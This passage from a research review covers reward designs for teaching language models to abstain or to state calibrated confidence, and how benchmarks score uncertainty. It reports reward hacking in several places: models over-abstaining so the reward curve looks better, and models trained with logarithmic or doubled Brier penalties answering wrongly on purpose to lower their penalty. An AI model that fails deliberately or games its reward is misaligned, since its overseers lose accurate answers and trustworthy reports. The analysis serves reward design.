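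In that situation, a model can raise its reward quickly by abstaining more often on all questions. Answering only the questions it is likely to get right would raise the reward further, but the model must first learn which ones those are. Gao and colleagues found that groups containing only errors and abstentions dominated early training, and every such group pushes the model towards abstaining. The model can then start to abstain on questions it could have answered.

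Once a model has almost stopped answering, training can do little to make it answer again. Che and colleagues show that the reward's effect on the tendency to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.01. The penalty for drifting from the reference model should counteract a collapse into abstention, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. In GRPO, about 92% of groups of eight contain only abstentions when P is 0.01, and those groups have no effect on the model.

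If a model loses reward on average when it answers, abstaining more often raises its average reward towards zero, which looks like progress on the training curve. Developers therefore need to track how many questions the model attempts as well as its reward. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that, within ten steps, stopped answering questions it could still solve.

Some models recover from abstaining too often. With a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but on only about 10% by step 300. To avoid the risk of excessive abstention, Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, then applying the abstention threshold after training.

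### When there are no abstentions to reinforce

The opposite failure occurs when a model never abstains during training. Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of MATH problems, even though the prompt allowed it. After Jha and colleagues trained it with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, though its accuracy at mathematics rose from 46% to 66%.

A common remedy is a supervised warm-up, in which the model first learns to imitate examples of abstention. Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the answers in their training data with "I don't know", fine-tuned Granite on that data, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model got 35% of MATH problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

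They present this as halving the untrained model's errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, the warm-up lowered accuracy by 31 points and errors by only 8. When the model did answer, it was right 57% of the time instead of 66%. Random labels teach a model to abstain on questions it can answer, which may explain part of these results. But labelling only the questions that Granite had got wrong worked even worse, perhaps because the model then abstained about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

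Another option is to prevent abstention from disappearing. Gao and colleagues split training into two stages. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention. When half of the first-stage questions used a reward that allowed abstention, the final model abstained on 40.6% of NQ questions.

### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

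Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, also replaces the fixed abstention reward with one that depends on the other rollouts. If at least one rollout in the group is correct, the method treats the question as within the model's knowledge, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1. The table compares KARL with the two fixed rewards on NQ, with results given as percentages of questions.

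| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| | Fixed ternary | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| | Fixed ternary | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

KARL kept more correct answers than the fixed ternary reward but also allowed more errors. Part of the reason is that it sets a lower threshold. Suppose every other rollout in a group of G attempts the question, each with probability p of being right. Abstaining then earns more than answering only if

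(1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹ > p

So p must be below about 0.20 for a group of eight and below about 0.13 for a group of 16. KARL can therefore reward a guess that is probably wrong, especially when the group is larger. Measured by correct answers minus wrong ones, KARL did better than the fixed reward with Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but worse with Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with 16 rollouts. The model also writes a short judgement of its own reasoning before it answers, and earns a reward if that judgement is accurate. After a supervised warm-up, the prompt offers "I don't know" as an option early in training but not later. On GSM8K, which supplied the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with ordinary GRPO answered 84.6% of questions correctly and 15.2% incorrectly. With REIN, it answered 85.0% correctly and 8.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 6.2%.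 Adding only the self-judgement raised accuracy by just 0.6 points, so almost all of the reduction in errors came from the abstention reward.

To check whether the abstentions were appropriate, Huang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and classed a question as beyond the model if none was right. On GSM8K, the model abstained on 71.3% of the questions beyond it, and these made up 82.6% of its abstentions. The figures for MATH were 65.7% and 78.4%. REIN therefore learned to recognise many of the questions it could not answer, but it still answered about a third of those in MATH.

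*TIAR* (2026) adapts the abstention reward to p, the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is the expected loss that abstaining avoids minus the expected gain it gives up. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, this equals 1 − 2p, so an abstention earns 0.8 when one attempt in ten succeeds and −0.8 when nine in ten do. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the break-even point is still p = 0.5, as with the fixed ternary reward, but the incentive on either side of it is stronger.

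### Explaining what is missing

When a question is flawed, a bare "I don't know" gives the user little help, so Liang and colleagues also rewarded their model, Abstain-R1, for explaining what is missing. On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for a correct explanation. On a solvable problem, it earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

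On the team's test, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and refusals with a correct explanation rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. However, the same training without unanswerable problems raised accuracy to 67.5%, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about 10 points.

Penalizing abstention on answerable questions cut the model's refusals on them from 36.2% to 20.4%. But the penalty also makes guessing more rewarding than admitting ignorance when the model can't solve an answerable question. Abstain-R1's reward therefore suits questions with missing information, but would be a poor choice for questions about obscure facts, such as birthdays, which have answers the model may not know.

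The supervised warm-up mainly improved the explanations. Without it, reinforcement learning still raised the refusal rate to 65.1%, but the model refused with a correct explanation on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions.

### Whether penalties stop a model from learning

Chen and Li argued for the right-or-wrong reward because a model improves only on problems it attempts. A penalty that makes a weak model abstain could therefore stop it from learning to solve hard problems. The lower accuracy of the ternary models on NQ doesn't confirm this, because a model can know an answer and still decline to give it.

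In a fairer test, He and colleagues made the models answer every question by setting RLEC's target to zero. The 4B model then got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training, and a 30B model got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%. Learning to abstain had barely reduced these models' ability. About 10% of RLEC's training examples had a target of zero, which carries no penalty, and others had low targets, so the model still had an incentive to attempt hard problems.

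Mohamadi and colleagues give similar evidence from their puzzles. The model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of them on the first try, and 92.5% when they asked it again each time it abstained. The model could therefore solve many of the puzzles it had declined, although repeated attempts would help most models to some extent.

KARL uses the right-or-wrong reward on half of the questions in its first stage, then concentrates on abstention. This order seems sensible for a model that starts with little skill. Once the model has learned what it can, more practice at guessing mainly produces errors.

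### Wrong reference answers

Penalties also make mistakes in the training data more harmful. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong and the model cannot tell which, even a model that always gives the true answer is marked correct only 90% of the time. With a penalty of 9, its average reward is 0.9 − 9 × 0.1, or zero, the same as for abstaining. Abstaining would then be the better choice on any question where the model was unsure of the true answer. With the right-or-wrong reward, the same faulty references would add noise but never favour abstention.

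A penalty of 1 is much safer. If 10% of the references are wrong, an answer is worth giving when the model's chance of being right is above about 56%, compared with 50% if all the references were correct. Developers who want a high threshold therefore need either very accurate references or a lower penalty in training with a stricter rule afterwards.

Graders can make the same kind of mistake when a correct answer has several possible wordings. Wei and colleagues regraded their main CRAG results with three language models and got error rates between 18.2% and 20.2%, so the choice of grader made little difference there. All three could still share some mistakes. The risk is greater for explanations, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judges may not recognise every valid one.

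### Transfer to new subjects

Several of these models also made fewer errors on questions unlike those in training. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, trained on CRAG, answered 30.9% of NQ questions wrongly from memory, down from 49.2%, with almost no change in accuracy. On GSM8K, its errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly. With KARL, Llama's errors on BioASQ's biomedical questions fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, while its accuracy rose from 55.8% to 57.7%. REIN's training on school mathematics reduced Qwen's errors on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, from 35.7% to 21.6%.

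Over-abstention can also carry over to other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Gao and colleagues' fixed-ternary Llama model abstained 28.1% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% before training to 53.4%. KARL lost only about 2 points on the same tasks. Abstain-R1's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on another team's benchmark, a much smaller improvement than on its own benchmark.

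Almost all of these tests use questions with one short answer that a program or another model can check. In a long answer, some claims may be well supported and others invented, and a single reward for answering or abstaining does not indicate which claims the model should leave out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is less suited to such answers.

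## Rewards for stating confidence accurately

When a model abstains, the user learns only that its confidence fell below some threshold, and with most ternary rewards the developer has to choose that threshold before training. If the model instead answered every question and stated how likely it was to be right, each user could decide which answers to rely on. The reward would then have to score the stated confidence as well as the answer.

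### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalty is the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the model states 0.7, but only 0.30 if it states 1, so this penalty encourages the model to overstate its confidence.

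Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is proper. Stating 0.7 now costs 0.21 on average, while stating 1 still costs 0.30. If p is the true chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Unlike the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, it has no upper limit. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and infinite at 100%.

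These rules were designed for forecasters, who can't change the weather they predict. A language model chooses the answer as well as the confidence, so it can lower its penalty by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. A training reward therefore has to encourage honest confidence without giving the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues add the two goals together in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier penalty:

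reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

If a model states confidence q in an answer, it receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is correct and −q² when it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, where the model receives p² on average.

For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns an expected reward of 0.49 by stating 0.7 and 0.40 by stating 1. With a 10% chance, it earns 0.01 by stating 0.1 and −0.8 by stating 1. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, has an expected reward of p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favors both accurate confidence and the most likely answer.

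RLCR does not stop the model from guessing. An "I don't know" with 0% confidence receives a reward of 0, slightly less than the 0.01 that a guess with a 10% chance of being right receives on average when the model states its confidence as 10%. Unlike the right-or-wrong reward, though, RLCR gives the model an incentive to label the guess as a guess. "Probably not right, but 30 September (10%)" is still a wrong answer if the date is false, but it is not a hallucination in the narrow sense.

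The RLCR reward is closely related to the ternary rewards that let a model abstain. One such reward gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above t. Stating a confidence of q in effect means answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a general version in which a developer can give some thresholds more weight than others. One RLCR model can therefore replace many models trained with different penalties, provided its stated confidence is accurate.

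The drawback of RLCR is a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the expected right-or-wrong reward but only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward.

### When deliberate failure pays

Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score in this formula. The table shows the expected reward of an honest model under four rewards. A model that gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence in it earns 0 under all four.

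| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 0.5 chance of being right and reports that confidence earns about −0.19 on average, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 0.65. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem below 0.5.

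The general condition is that a correct answer must earn at least as much total reward as a wrong one at the same stated confidence. When a model states 5% confidence and is right, its calibration penalty is larger than if it had been wrong, so the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the difference. With the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2q, where q is the stated confidence. It never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is always enough. With the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed correctness reward is always enough.

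Damani and colleagues showed the failure with a simple prediction task. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Trained with RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the logarithmic version, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but predicted no draws correctly.

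They did not see this collapse on the factual questions in HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. However, their test supplied all the relevant paragraphs, so it could have missed a model that gave up only on the hardest questions.

Tan and colleagues found that kind of selective failure when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on four datasets. The table gives accuracy on three of them. In the modified HotpotQA, they removed two paragraphs at random from each question, so some questions lacked relevant evidence. DeepMath contains difficult math problems.

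| Reward | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
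| Logarithmic penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This matches the theory, because hard questions are more often below the break-even point. A developer who tested only on the ordinary HotpotQA would have missed the drop in accuracy.

In the last two rows, which had no reward for correctness, accuracy never exceeded 0.03% on any of the four datasets. A model that states its confidence accurately has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero only if the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and it is much easier to be certain to be wrong. Some of the answers were "Unknown" with 0% confidence, so the near-zero accuracy resembles the collapse into refusal seen with ternary rewards more than a large number of false statements.

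The theory describes the best policy, but training can fall short of it. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards, which penalises overconfidence particularly heavily, satisfies all their conditions but lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. By contrast, a logarithmic penalty with its weight reduced to about 0.19 left accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. At that weight, a model gets more reward by failing deliberately only when its true chance of being right is very low.

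### Training the confidence without the answer

A developer can also prevent deliberate failure by not applying the calibration reward to the answer. *Rewarding Doubt*, which Stangel and colleagues published in 2025, uses a logarithmic score, clipped to keep the penalty finite, and has no separate reward for correctness. According to Damani and colleagues, it found that a model can keep its accuracy when the reward applies only to its stated confidence and the analysis before it. *Rewarding Doubt* did not test long reasoning.

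Damani and colleagues adapted the idea to a reasoning model that had already gone through RLVR, using the Brier score as the calibration reward. Accuracy fell to zero when they applied this reward to the whole response. When they applied it only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy was 62.0%, about the same as RLCR's, and ECE was 0.08, so the stated confidence was close to the right level on average. But AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR, which means the stated confidence did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

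They suggest that RLVR may have left the model with too little variety for further training to use. They tested their own adaptation of *Rewarding Doubt*, so these results do not show how well the original method performed in its own setting.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model could not reliably answer many of them. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with them, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. The team used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids one known source of overconfidence.

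The table compares this model with the base model, a model trained with RLVR, and the RLVR model combined with a classifier. The classifier is a second 7B model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are correct. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
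|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR was far better calibrated than the one trained with RLVR, so its stated confidence better reflected how likely its answers were to be wrong. But it answered wrongly slightly more often, 37.9% of the time against 37.0% with RLVR.

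According to the paper, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 and raised it only on the other datasets, from 0.40 to 0.46. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. The RLVR model's error rates were 37% and 46%, so it must have stated close to 100% nearly every time. If all the base model's calibration error was overconfidence, it stated about 93% on average in both settings. RLVR would then have raised confidence by about 7 points in both, which can explain both results because accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA and by less than 1 point elsewhere.

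The comparison favours RLCR because the RLVR model had not been trained to state a confidence or analyse its uncertainty. To test how much the analysis mattered, the team prompted the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis, but its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09, still far below RLVR's. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Skipping the analysis also shortened the average response from 249 tokens to 113, which may justify the small loss of calibration in some products.

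The classifier is a more demanding comparison, since it was also trained to estimate correctness. Its ECE was only slightly worse than RLCR's, but its confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers on unfamiliar questions. It also requires running a second model. RLCR did not have this advantage in accuracy of confidence on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, and the classifier had the higher AUROC, at 0.78 against 0.67.

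A short round of fine-tuning on examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 as well, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The team found that this model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

RLCR also improved calibration in two other models trained on HotpotQA, though the size of the benefit depended on the model. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with RLVR.

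### Reading confidence from probabilities

In RLCR the model writes its confidence as text, so training can reinforce only the numbers the model already writes. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that models mostly write the same few numbers, even after calibration training, so right and wrong answers often get the same confidence. Random variation in the written numbers also increases the Brier penalty by an amount equal to its variance.

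Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. At the end of a response, a program reads the probabilities that the model gives to these tokens and calculates

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

If the model gives 60% probability to the first token and 20% to the second, its confidence is 0.75. This number is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can calculate directly how to adjust them to bring the confidence closer to a target. For example, training can lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.94 even if the model has never written a lower number. The usual right-or-wrong reward still trains the answer.

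The target is the same as in DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method of rewarding the answer and the confidence separately. Averaging the rollout's correctness with its group's success rate makes the target less noisy than a plain 1 or 0, but it also pulls confidence towards the model's average for the question. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time, and one chain of thought has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer. With groups of eight, the best confidence under this target is about 0.73, which understates that answer's chance of being right.

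CREDO also gives more weight to surprising rollouts, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes, when it trains the answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on seven mathematics test sets, with one training run per method.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
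| CREDO, confidence trained only by reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

ECE was much worse when Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through the reward, so the direct adjustment matters. However, a small predictor attached to an ordinary GRPO model also achieved most of the calibration gain over GRPO. The accuracy gain had more than one source, since accuracy fell to 72.1% without the extra weight on surprising rollouts and to 70.9% when the model no longer wrote an analysis of its uncertainty.

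In these experiments, Fan and colleagues also tested RLCR, with less favourable results than Damani and colleagues had reported. Averaged over three runs, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.199 to 0.159 on mathematics and from 0.182 to 0.075 on programming, but it also lowered accuracy by between 2 and 3 points on both. Fan and colleagues describe GRPO as including the division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues had removed. If their RLCR runs used it too, that could explain part of the difference.

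### Several answers with separate confidences

When a model gives only one answer, with 40% confidence, the user doesn't learn what the alternatives are. A doctor with an uncertain diagnosis, for example, would want to know them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR to such cases by training Qwen3-8B to write three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty over all three.

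The paper tested the method on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), HotpotQA with relevant paragraphs missing, and short programming tasks (MBPP). The table compares the first of the three answers with the answer from a model trained by ordinary RLCR.

| Test | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, first of three | ECE, one answer | ECE, first of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
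| Modified HotpotQA | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On DDXPlus, the model found more of the correct diagnoses than three separate samples from the single-answer model did, and it used about 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was correct less often, which matters if users read only the first line.

On HotpotQA, calibration became much worse because the model tended to make the confidences in its three answers add up to 100%. The right answer is often not among the three when evidence is missing, and the list contained it less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower. In principle, the reward penalises totals that are too high, but the model rarely tried lower ones during training, so the reward had few chances to reinforce them.

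### New subjects and missing information

Calibration learned on one kind of question transfers only partly to others. Outside HotpotQA, RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 is less than half of RLVR's, but stated confidence still differs from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar datasets is often high in absolute terms. They also asked the model the same question several times and added up the confidences of its different answers. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, as they should be for answers that exclude one another, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 100%.

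An average over datasets can also hide accidental successes. The RLVR model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it was right about 90% of the time and always reported near certainty. Reporting the same confidence on obscure factual questions would produce a large ECE. To test whether a model adjusts its confidence to a new subject, developers need datasets on which it does badly as well as datasets on which it does well.

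CREDO's results are encouraging but cover a narrower change of subject. Fan and colleagues trained models on programming and tested them on mathematics problems, where CREDO had an ECE of 0.117, against 0.170 for RLCR and 0.335 for GRPO. In both subjects, a program can check the answers and a model can look for errors in its reasoning. The results don't show whether a model trained with CREDO can judge its memory of an obscure birthday.

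Tan and colleagues leave open how to reward responses to unanswerable questions. If a question lacks necessary information, the model could say so with 100% confidence, or it could speculate and state a confidence near zero. The first response is more useful, but it can earn a higher reward only if the reference answer is that the information is missing.

### Long answers

A single confidence score also poorly describes an answer that makes many claims. If an answer makes ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, 60% is an accurate confidence that all ten are true, but the reader cannot tell from it which claim to check.

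LoVeC (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each sentence its own confidence. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the reward is a logarithmic score that depends on the stated confidence and on whether a grader judges the sentence to be true. The method needs a reliable judgement of every sentence, as step-by-step factuality rewards do. If calibration is the only goal, a model can also score well by stating obvious facts with high confidence and leaving out uncertain details that the reader needs. RLCR avoids a similar problem on short questions by rewarding correct answers, but a long answer would also need a reward for being informative.

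### Whether people would use the numbers

These training experiments measured calibration on benchmarks and did not test how people respond to the stated confidence. The clearest evidence that stated confidence has practical value comes from programs that use it automatically. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. Fan and colleagues kept only the 80% of mathematics answers with the highest confidence. Of these, 96.2% were correct with CREDO, 91.5% with GRPO and 91.0% with RLCR.

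A program can apply a confidence threshold consistently, and CREDO's finer scale offered 372 possible thresholds on mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR. People may not benefit from such precision. Someone who sees a date marked "10% confident" might ignore the date, look it up, or remember it but forget the confidence level. If most users forget the confidence level, a labelled guess could mislead them almost as much as an unlabelled one.

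Instead of relying on the user's judgement, a product could apply a confidence threshold after training, as Che and colleagues propose, with a stricter one for a medical service than for a quiz app. The threshold is only as reliable as the model's calibration on the questions users ask. When the RLVR model trained on HotpotQA answered questions from unfamiliar datasets with a stated confidence of 80–90%, it was right only about 30% of the time, so a threshold of 80% would have let most of those errors through.

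## Changing how benchmarks score uncertainty

Models trained to abstain or report their confidence are still compared on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for either. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that better training methods are not enough, because developers who judge these methods by accuracy have little reason to adopt them. Adding hallucination tests does little to change this, because developers weigh a good result on one such test against worse results on many accuracy tests. The OpenAI preprint quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

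Cleaning up the pretraining text would not solve the problem either, because the theorem on pretraining errors already assumes that the text has no mistakes and may contain many abstentions.

### The survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench, in which models fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

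| How the benchmark grades | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice and reference answers | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Checks by a program | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Score from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

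Even WildBench, which uses real user conversations, may favour guessing. Under its scoring instructions, a response that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

The survey is small and deliberately covers prominent benchmarks, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for all benchmarks. HELM also has a safety leaderboard, which includes a test of social bias where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. IFEval tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing 300 words without commas. Abstaining is rarely a sensible response to such instructions, so giving no credit for it does little harm there.

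### From benchmark to training reward

The argument depends on several links between how a benchmark is graded and how a model behaves, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The survey documents the grading, and developers' publications show that they report these scores. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on all three. Developers often report only accuracy on SimpleQA, although its creators designed it to separate errors from abstentions.

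The next step in the argument, that developers shape their models to raise these scores, is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues give no example of a developer rejecting a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. As a counterexample, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a lower score does not always stop a developer from releasing a model that guesses less.

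The link between benchmark scoring and the training reward is also an inference. Right-or-wrong rewards resemble right-or-wrong benchmarks, but developers may use both simply because a program can easily check short answers. If so, new benchmark rules would change how developers compare finished models, but not necessarily the reward used in reinforcement learning.

### Stating the target in the question

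Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise errors and tell the model about the penalty. Each question would state a confidence target, t, and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. An error would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of zero, the model would be told to make its best guess.

The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds, so a model that was 70% confident would gain 0.1 points on average by ignoring the instruction and answering. With a penalty of 3, it would lose 0.2. The version in *Nature* corrects the error.

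Some human exams work in a similar way. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and the AMC mathematics contests in the United States have deducted marks for errors or given partial credit for blanks, and so did earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. Candidates know the marking rules from the instructions, so they can work out when a guess is worthwhile. With five options, a penalty of only a quarter of a mark makes a random guess worth zero on average. But that penalty discourages answering only when a candidate's confidence is under 20%, far below the targets of 75% and 90% proposed for language models.

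Error penalties are an old idea in hallucination research, but most earlier tests did not mention them in the prompt. When the penalty is unstated, a model has to trade accuracy against caution without knowing how it will be scored. The model in the earlier example answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it answers everything, it scores 55 without a penalty and 10 with a penalty of 1. If it answers only the 50, it scores 50 in both cases. Neither policy is best under both rules. If the question states the rule, the same model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when there is one, scoring 55 and 50.

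Kalai and colleagues observed this when they ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule and then with an instruction never to abstain. (Their figures differ somewhat from those OpenAI had published earlier.) With no rule, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of questions unanswered and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore ranked lower on accuracy because of its caution. That caution was sensible, since the extra answers added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 of errors.

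### Behavioural calibration

A model is behaviourally calibrated if, at every stated target, it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and abstains otherwise. The preprint's definition accidentally reverses this and has the model abstain when the chance is above the target. The model does not have to state a probability, so an evaluator can test it by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the correct answers, errors and abstentions.

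A model whose beliefs do not depend on the target should never decline a question at a target of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. The answers it adds when the target falls provide another test. Suppose a model answers 40 questions at a target of 0.9 and another 20 when the target drops to 0.75. Its chance of being right on each of the added 20 should be between 75% and 90%, so about 15 to 18 of them should be correct. A test that checks only whether overall accuracy exceeds the target is easier to pass, because correct answers to many very easy questions can offset a group of bad guesses.

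### A test on four frontier models

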